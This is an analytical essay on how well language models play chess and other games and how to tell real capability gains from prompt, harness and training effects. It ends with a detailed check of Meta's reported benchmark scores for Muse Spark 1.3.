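The best-known puzzle about language models and games began in September 2023, when OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text rather than replying to messages as a chat model does. In a thread on X, Slatton (2023) estimated its chess rating at about 1800, the level of a strong club player. It beat a Stockfish level rated 1700, lost respectably to one rated 2000 and made no illegal moves. Slatton had earlier hoped GPT-4, a far more capable model in most ways, would reach about 1000, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

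The gap lasted for more than a year. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tried a range of newer models and found that nearly all of them played terribly, while the old gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still played well.

Memorised games can't explain how well the model plays chess. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, gave it the heading of a game record, with Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, followed by the moves so far, and it predicted the next move. Carlini played a few dozen games in positions that had never occurred online, and the model still played remarkably well.

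A better explanation is that OpenAI's training data contained many good chess games. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, says that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games as lists of moves, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024), Willison suggests that this is why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. But the paper describes GPT-4's data, and OpenAI may have trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on different data. The disclosure also makes GPT-4's failure harder to explain, because GPT-4 was trained on those games.

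Dynomight's later experiments, which Willison summarises, point to the chat format. Two changes to the prompt made the biggest difference for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models:

- Dynomight put three examples in the prompt, each with a list of moves and a valid reply.
- Dynomight told the model to repeat all the moves of the game before adding its own.

With three examples in the prompt and the game's moves repeated, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Three examples are too few to teach chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability. Repeating the moves probably helped because it made the chat resemble the game records in the training data.

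The strength of the players described in the prompt affects how well a model plays, too. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model, did much better when the prompt asked for the best next move in a game between strong players. A model that has learned to predict the moves of both good and bad players needs some indication of which kind to produce. Carlini's heading, which listed the players' ratings as 2900 and 2800, would have had the same effect.

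Good games in the training data and an unhelpful chat format together explain most of the anomaly. It is less clear whether chat tuning also damaged the ability. GPT-4o remained slightly worse than the older model even with the best prompts, which might reflect a small loss of ability or might mean that a better prompt had not been found. Testing one model before and after chat tuning, with the same game record as the prompt, would distinguish between these explanations.

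### Was the chess ability emergent?

If the model's training data resembled GPT-4's, OpenAI had selected the chess games in it by the strength of the players, and the model's chess ability was at least partly the result of deliberate preparation. That weakens the case for calling the ability emergent, which in 2023 rested on the model seeming to have picked up chess by itself while learning to predict text. The ability also doesn't fit Wei's definition of emergence, in which larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack, because more capable models appeared to have lost it.

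Two checks would have prevented the mistake. One is to find out whether the developer chose training data with the ability in mind. Outsiders usually can't do this, and OpenAI's disclosure came three months after Slatton's posts, in an appendix to a paper on a different subject. The other check, which anyone can do for a few dollars, is to try several prompts on the models that seem to lack the ability, because a sudden difference between two models may disappear when the prompt includes three worked examples.

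An ability that a developer prepared for can still be useful on new problems, as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct showed in Carlini's games.

### A hundred new chess puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 positions that appear nowhere else. A program starts each game with six random moves for each side, and the chess engine Stockfish, set to a random strength, plays the rest. Stockfish at full strength then looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program discards positions in which the best move is an obvious capture. The model receives each position as text and gets a point only for naming the best move.

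When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, no frontier model scored as much as 40%. Five human players each tried about 20 of the puzzles:

| Player's rating | Puzzles solved | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

These figures are rough. With 20 puzzles and a true success rate of 75%, chance alone typically moves a score by about 10 points, which may be why the player rated 2265 did worse than the one rated 2035. The human players' puzzles were also slightly harder than the full set. By October 2026, AI models had averaged 5.4 points lower on them, so the best humans were probably even further ahead of the December 2025 models than the raw scores suggest.

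New positions, like the remade school-mathematics test, rule out memorised answers but not practice on similar puzzles. Epoch AI has published the code that generates the puzzles, so a developer could produce a million more for training.

Training a model on easy chess puzzles may not help it solve harder ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI trained models only on easy puzzles. The models' average score across all test puzzles rose, but they did no better on the hard ones than before. A company could therefore truthfully report a higher average for a model that had not improved on hard puzzles.

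How testers run a model also affects its puzzle score. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations had often used up their token allowance without answering. In the new version of the benchmark, a model that runs out has to name a move immediately, and Epoch has rerun every model it could.

### Beating an opponent who moves at random

Many models still had difficulty finishing a game of chess in 2025. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had each model play 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. On each turn the model could see the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it repeatedly failed to give a valid instruction.

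Among 44 models, the 15 that write out long reasoning before they answer won an average of 45% of their chess games, compared with 0.7% for the other 29. Only OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, won every game. The models without long reasoning lost 72% of their games by breaking the rules for giving instructions, so most of the failures had little to do with chess skill. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, usually failing to checkmate an opponent that had no plan.

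The researchers then matched the best models with a chess engine at various strengths. At low effort, o3 reached a rating of 758, about 1,000 points below Slatton's estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, although o3 was nearly two years newer and much better at most things. The two ratings come from games against different opponents, but the set-up probably explains more of the gap. Kolasani and colleagues showed the models only the current board, not the earlier moves, so a model couldn't continue a game record, the method that had worked in 2023.

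So neither rating is a good measure of these models' chess knowledge. The rating of 758 does show how well o3 performed when it had to work from the board and give instructions in a fixed format, which may be more relevant to someone who wants to use a model as an agent.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A more careful way to detect reliance on training data is to vary how familiar the positions are. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the Past?*, used three groups of 500 positions:

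- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Less familiar positions came from playing ten random moves from the start, and none was in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had ten pieces for each side in random places.

The paper scores each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss for GPT-5 with minimal and moderate reasoning. The losses of 12 and 299 are stated in the paper's text, and the other four are calculated from its averages and percentages.

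| Positions | Minimal reasoning | Moderate reasoning | Tokens used with moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | 3,400 |
| Less familiar | 466 | 69 | 11,800 |
| Unfamiliar | 873 | 299 | 17,000 |

GPT-5 played well in familiar positions and badly in unfamiliar ones. With minimal reasoning, its legal moves in the unfamiliar positions were no better than random legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on remembered patterns, and that reasoning mostly helps a model recall the right pattern. They base the second claim on the smaller percentage improvement that each token of reasoning brought in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones.

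That finding depends on using percentages. With moderate reasoning, the average loss fell by about 40 in familiar positions and about 570 in unfamiliar ones. The reduction per token was about three times as large in the unfamiliar positions. Neither calculation is clearly right, because a careless move does little harm in a quiet opening but may lose a queen when the pieces are scattered at random. Still, reasoning removed two thirds of the loss in positions unlike anything in the database, so it seems to do more than retrieve memories.

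The study also did not test human players for comparison. People learn chess from normal positions too, and some would surely play worse with the pieces placed at random. The experiment is good evidence that familiarity affected GPT-5's play, but weaker evidence of a limit that applies to all language models. The researchers also forecast that improvement on unfamiliar positions would almost stop within two more generations. They based this on only two steps between generations, and they rightly advise caution.

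### Ten games in one leaderboard

The broadest current comparison is Game Arena, which Google runs on its data-science site Kaggle. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 39 models from four companies after about 147,000 matches. The ten games include chess, checkers, poker, bargaining and a team game of word clues, and each counts equally toward the overall rating. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313.

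Developers could also train models on these games. Researchers have worked out perfect play for checkers and Four in a Row, so a program could generate flawless training examples for both.

The separate ratings for chess and checkers suggest that the models' preparation differs. The next table shows each company's average rank across the two games, where 1st is best and 39th is worst.

| Company | Models | Average rank in chess | Average rank in checkers |
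|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 6th | 14th |
| OpenAI | 14 | 19th | 20th |
| xAI | 5 | 25th | 34th |
| Anthropic | 12 | 28th | 18th |

Chess and checkers are both board games for two players with no hidden information. All eight Google models are in the top 12 at chess, but three of them are 20th or lower at checkers. Claude Opus 4.6 is 38th at chess and 25th at checkers. If results depended only on a general ability to plan, each company's models should rank about the same in both games.

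Different amounts of chess in the training data would explain this pattern, as they probably did in 2023. The pattern doesn't show that Google tuned its models to its own leaderboard, since a company might include chess games for many reasons or collect more of them. But a model's chess rating alone is a poor guide to its strength at board games, and even less reliable as a measure of its general ability.

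Some differences between models' game results may come from how much reasoning they do. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings in the leaderboard's first release, 247 and 243. Opus 5 beat Sol at the board games other than chess, using 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn. Sol won at poker, by 118 games to 82, and at bargaining, using more than twice as many tokens as Opus 5. Plomecka and colleagues present these results as differences in skill, but each model won where it did more reasoning, so equal token budgets might have produced a different result.

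### An obscure board game

Testers can limit the effect of familiarity by choosing a game that hardly anyone has written about. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a complex card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the part that Epoch uses. There are 21 objectives, and the best human score is 21.

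EBR-bench measures whether a model improves at a board game with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes the first results. Each model had the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and could keep notes between games. It played 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of its playthroughs counted toward its score. The models' scores stayed roughly flat however often they played, and were far below an expert's 20 objectives.

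The models mostly failed at basic tactics. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, while a player who moves at random gets about five. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although a strong deck can allow twice the score of a weak one.

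Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. It added 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch considered modest for something close to an answer key. Epoch later replaced it with a guide that recommended a particular deck and listed explicit steps, and scores rose more. The first guide was therefore part of the reason for the small gain in July. The models were better at following explicit instructions than at applying general advice.

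Epoch AI took the July results as evidence that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the kinds of material they were trained on. It added that focused training could plausibly raise the scores, and that companies probably just hadn't prioritized this. That was a fair reading of the models available in July.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models have scored above the median human on average since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, and have occasionally matched the best human. The human scores come from 13 people who played under conditions close to the models'. Part of Astra's improvement came from one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human had found the same strategy. Epoch has since banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

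Newer models also learn from practice. Epoch compares a model's score when it gets ten playthroughs with its score when it gets two. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three.

A model's gain from practice is harder for a company to tune than its score. If a company had trained its model on Earthborne Rangers, the model should play well from the start and have less to learn. A model that starts badly and improves by five objectives must be learning from its own experience. The company may still have trained it to take useful notes in other long games, but that skill would help in many kinds of work.

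EBR-bench scores also depend on the harness. When a model's record of the game gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. Summarising earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or almost three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 12. An outsider who tested only one setting could have misjudged either model.

Models have also improved quickly at better-known games. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) reports that frontier models win this popular card-based video game over 90% of the time on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest, when a few months earlier they could barely win at all. Scores have also risen on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. Together, these gains make a general improvement at games more likely than separate tuning for each benchmark. But a company could produce that improvement by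 training on a wide range of games.

### Does training for coding make models worse at games?

None of these game results shows that coding training made a model worse at games. Game Arena doesn't list a coding version of any model alongside the general version of the same model.

Comparing models from different companies can misleadingly suggest that training for coding weakens other abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on Epoch AI's software engineering index and GPT-6 Astra scores 164. In Game Arena, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 249 points at checkers and by 674 points at chess, which gives it an expected score of 98% in chess games between them. But Fable's weaker play may have nothing to do with coding, because the two companies also differ in their data, their methods and probably the amount of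 chess in training.

Successive models from one company make a slightly better comparison. Anthropic concentrates on coding, so if coding training steadily harmed play, its newer models should get worse at games. These are the Game Arena ratings of five versions of Claude Opus, from oldest to newest:

| Model | Chess | Checkers | All ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 885 | 147 |
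| Claude Opus 4.7 | 284 | 946 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 622 | 1075 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 1162 | 248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 976 | 1109 | 226 |

The chess ratings rose with every release, but the overall rating fell with Opus 4.7 and again with Opus 5.5, both times by more than chance would easily explain. Shorter reasoning may have caused the second fall, since Opus 5.5 used less than a quarter as many tokens per turn as Opus 5 at chess and little more than a third as many at checkers. The first fall has no such obvious explanation, because Opus 4.7 used more tokens than Opus 4.6 at both games. It also improved at both, so it must have done worse at other games. Coding training might be the reason, but so might any other change between the two releases.

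In Li and colleagues' experiment, training a small instruction-tuned model on coding made it slightly worse at the number game Countdown and better at puzzles about liars. This is still the closest controlled evidence, but neither task resembles a long game against an opponent.

A developer could test whether coding training had weakened its model elsewhere by having copies from before and after the training play each other at a game the model hadn't practised. If the training had lowered the model's rating by 50 points, the older copy would have an expected score of about 57% against the newer one. A difference of that size would reach two standard errors after only about 200 games, with each copy moving first in half of them.

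## Judging one release from start to finish: Meta's Muse Spark 1.3

On 2 September 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and reported that it had solved 75.4% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of long software jobs. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same week with a score of 74.1%. Marie (2026) warned in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that anyone relying only on the published scores might conclude that Meta now had the best model for agentic coding.

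Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and didn't claim to have beaten GPT-6. The lead over GPT-6 appears only if you put two companies' tables side by side. It is 1.3 points, or between one and two of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, so chance could easily explain it. Meta's own progress is more surprising, because Muse Spark 1.2, released four weeks earlier, scores 55.0% on the same test, 20.4 points lower.

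### What Meta published

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page gives results on 11 benchmarks. These are six of them, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (long software jobs) | 55.0 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Atlas (questions about a project's code) | 46.2 | 59.4 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.9 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
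| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer, partial credit) | 47.6 | 66.9 | 62.7 | 68.3 |
| AutomationBench (office automation) | 38.2 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| MRCR (finding passages in very long texts) | 55.5 | 98.1 | 73.8 | not given |

Across all 11, Muse Spark 1.3 leads on four, ties on one and trails at least one rival on six, so Meta didn't hide every unflattering result. But it reported no tests of mathematics, factual knowledge or writing.

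Meta ran the new model at "max", its highest effort setting, and the old one at "xhigh". Developers couldn't use max at launch because Meta was still testing its safety, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026). Outside testers have since run the new model at max.

According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing From DeepSWE's* (2026), Meta ran DeepSWE with a plain harness called mini-swe-agent and took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard of Datacurve, the company behind the test. The leaderboard uses the same harness, so this is one of the fairer comparisons in the table. Datacurve also publishes a margin of error for each score, but Meta gave none for its own. A single pass over the test's 113 tasks can't produce Meta's score of 75.4% (85 successes make 75.2% and 86 make 76.1%), so Meta probably averaged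 several runs.

For other benchmarks, Meta used the highest comparable result from its own runs, official leaderboards or rivals' announcements. It warned that its settings for other companies' models might not be the best ones. Some of the numbers differ widely from those published elsewhere. Marie points out that Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. With Anthropic's figure, Muse Spark 1.3 would trail Opus 5 by 8.5 points instead of 1.4. On AutomationBench, Meta's figure for Opus 5 is higher than Anthropic's, at 50.3% compared with 26.9%. The companies probably used different versions of the test or different set-ups.

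### Independent runs of the same tests

By 4 September, Datacurve's leaderboard still had no result for Muse Spark 1.3, so the 75.4% rested on Meta's word.

Terminal-Bench allows a better check. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports 86% for the max setting, against Meta's 88.8%. Artificial Analysis had measured 80% for version 1.2, against Meta's 82.9%. Meta's figures are about 3 points higher for both versions, but the gain between versions is about 6 points whoever runs the test. This is good evidence that the improvement on Terminal-Bench is real.

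Meta's set-up may explain the extra 3 points. GodelNumbering, a commenter on Hacker News, complained that Meta tested version 1.1 with up to six processor cores and 8 GB of memory, more than the official limits for most of the 89 tasks. Meta may not have done this with version 1.3. If it did, GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage, since Meta ran both models in its own framework.

Muse Spark's 5.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Atlas is harder to judge, because scores also depend on the harness. On Scale Labs' *SWE ATLAS* leaderboard, GPT-5.4 scores 40.8% with OpenAI's Codex harness and 36.3% with mini-swe-agent. A similar 4.5-point difference would account for most of Muse Spark's lead.

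### Tests Meta did not report

CursorBench 4.1 tests models on vague requests taken from real sessions in Cursor's code editor. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 41.9% at max effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 40.9%. The two models are also close on DeepSWE, as you would expect if Meta's DeepSWE result reflects coding ability and not just familiarity with that benchmark. CursorBench has no entry for Muse Spark 1.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so you can't use it to check the 20-point gain or to compare Muse Spark 1.3 with OpenAI's newer model.

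Muse Spark 1.3's score on this test rises sharply with effort, from 21.3% at the minimal setting to 34.6% at xhigh and 41.9% at max. At xhigh, the setting developers could use at launch, it scores lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which gets 37.4% at the equivalent level.

Two smaller pieces of evidence are mixed. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* results, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 22.6% on a test of spreadsheet work, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 22.9%. But MindStudio's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3* describes a hands-on trial in which the model failed to build a working small game. That one failure is very weak evidence, because a model that fails a quarter of DeepSWE's tasks can be expected to fail some projects.

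GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 Max in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, with 63.1% to 58.2% on the index of 6 October. Vals AI runs its own tests on work in fields such as finance, software and healthcare.

This doesn't prove that Meta tuned its model to DeepSWE, because the index measures a different mix of work. For example, if an index weights coding and finance equally, a model that is 1 point better than its rival at coding and 11 points worse at finance will finish 5 points behind, even if its coding lead is real. Muse Spark's lead on DeepSWE was also so small that the order could reverse on another coding test even if no one did anything wrong.

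Vals AI or another tester would need to run Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 on the same new software tasks, at the same effort, to find out whether the coding gain carries over. A gain of 20 points on DeepSWE and almost none on those tasks would be a good reason to suspect that the training was too narrow.

In September, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3 Max a score of 62 on its general index, behind only models from Anthropic. In November, its *Muse Spark 1.3* page gave a score of 37, below the median of 44 for models in the same price range. But the company had revised the index in the meantime, replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0, for example. The lower score could just mean that the new tests are harder, and newer models had probably raised the median. Scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 on the revised index would show whether Muse Spark's score had fallen more than those of the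 models it matched in September.

### Is the coding score higher than predicted?

Predicting the DeepSWE score properly requires a general capability score calculated without DeepSWE, as well as DeepSWE's difficulty and slope on the same scale. Epoch AI gave the first Muse Spark 154 on its index in April, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, but version 1.3 doesn't seem to have a public score. Epoch AI needs results on at least four benchmarks to calculate one.

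Artificial Analysis' September index offers a rough substitute:

| Model | General index | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 57 | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 59 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 61 | 73.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 63 | 74.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 66 | 67.4% |

A model halfway between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 should score about 73.5% on DeepSWE, so Muse Spark 1.3 is only 2 points above that. Such predictions are unreliable, however. Fable 5.1 has the highest general score but a much lower DeepSWE result, although Anthropic may have tested it under different conditions.

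Of Meta's two models, version 1.2 has the more unusual scores. It scored almost 19 points below Gemini 3.8 Flash on DeepSWE but only 2 points below it on the general index. Meta may therefore have given version 1.3 a kind of practice that its rivals' models had already had. If so, the 20-point gain overstates Muse Spark's general improvement, but the final score doesn't suggest that 1.3 was prepared for the test more heavily than those rivals' models were.

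### Signs of a cost elsewhere

Meta had increased its coding training in the previous release, Muse Spark 1.2. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and trained the model together with Muse Code, its own coding harness. After that release, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a loss of 2 points on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and 1 point on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

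Both losses had disappeared by version 1.3. At xhigh effort, SciCode rose from 56% to 59% and Humanity's Last Exam from 45% to 47%. Scores also rose from 90% to 94% on GPQA Diamond and from 18% to 26% on CritPt, which covers research-level physics.

There is no comparable evidence on mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and Meta published nothing to compare with it. Running versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on the same new mathematics problems would show whether the coding training had helped or hurt.

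On a factual recall test, accuracy fell from 45% to 42% at xhigh and 44% at max. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the model more often declining to answer when unsure, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model lost knowledge.

The most suspicious result concerns long texts. Muse Spark's score for finding passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens rose by almost 43 points, but its score on Artificial Analysis' test of reasoning over long documents fell from 83% to 79%. Meta may have trained the model heavily on the narrower skill. Still, version 1.2 already did well on the reasoning test, so there was less room to improve, and finding a passage is only one part of understanding a document.

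There is little evidence on how well the model writes. Version 1.1 had a rating of 1490 on the Arena's text leaderboard in July, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, and ApX Machine Learning's *Muse Spark 1.3* page lists the new model at 1498. Voters there judge all kinds of conversation, so better answers to technical questions could hide a decline in creative writing. A blind comparison of prose from the three versions would be more useful.

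Game Arena has no Meta models, so it would have to add at least two versions of Muse Spark before anyone could compare their game results.

### Meta's side

Meta's page openly describes the model as "tuned for long-horizon coding workflows", a sensible aim for a product sold to programmers. TechRepublic reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called the release the company's "biggest jump so far on model performance" and said it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at software development. The CursorBench result at max effort is consistent with the second claim, though the lead is only 1 point.

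Muse Spark 1.3 Max is also cheap, averaging $2.89 per task on CursorBench, compared with $7.60 for GPT-5.6 Sol at max. Meta says the new version needs about 25% fewer tokens, but that figure comes from its own coding work. Artificial Analysis found that the model read about 57% more tokens per task in agent tests than version 1.2, which raised the average cost per task on its index from $0.40 to $0.55. Even so, no other model that scored 59 or more on the index was cheaper.

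Marie's criticism that companies assemble tables from scores measured in different ways applies to the whole industry. Marie doesn't show that Meta trained on test questions.

### The results of the checks

| Check | Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent run, DeepSWE | None on the public leaderboard by 4 September | The 75.4% was unconfirmed |
| Independent run, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86% against Meta's 88.8%, with the same 6-point gain | Real progress on this test |
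| Unreported coding test | 41.9% on CursorBench, against 40.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding ability that extends beyond Meta's chosen tests |
| Different mix of tasks | 58.2% on the Vals index, against 63.1% for GPT-6 Astra | Astra is better on that mix; no proof of tuning |
| Predicted coding score | No general capability score; about 2 points high on a rough substitute | No obvious excess over rivals |
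| Leaked questions | No published memory test or comparison with new tasks | Undecided |
| Equal practice | Impossible for outsiders without access to the weights or fine-tuning | Undecided |
| Long texts | Passage-finding up 43 points, reasoning down 4 | Possible narrow practice |
| Science and knowledge | Science up; factual accuracy down 1 to 3 points | Little sign of a cost |
| Mathematics, writing and games | No direct before-and-after tests | Undecided |

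### Where the 20 points probably came from

Changed test conditions almost certainly contributed, because Meta compared version 1.3 at max effort with version 1.2 at xhigh. Raising effort from xhigh to max adds 7.3 points on CursorBench but only about 1 point on Terminal-Bench. An increase of 7.3 points would be over a third of the DeepSWE gain. The choice of harness also matters. According to Agentpedia, Meta had shown version 1.2 at 59.3% on DeepSWE with Muse Code, and measuring from that score would cut the gain to 16.1 points. Running version 1.3 on DeepSWE at xhigh would show how much of the gain came from extra effort.

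Practice on this type of task very likely contributed to the gain too, and may be the largest part of it. Meta said it had trained heavily on coding, and version 1.2 had been unusually weak on DeepSWE for its general level. There isn't enough evidence to estimate how many points the practice added.

Better general ability probably explains some of the gain. The science scores rose without a change from xhigh to max, on tests that look nothing like software repair. Practice on science questions could also have raised them, so it is unclear how much general ability contributed.

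It is also unclear whether leaked answers played any role, though nothing published suggests they did. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects, so Meta would be less likely to collect them by accident than the old fixes in SWE-bench. The best test would be to run both versions of Muse Spark at the same effort on new tasks from the same writers.
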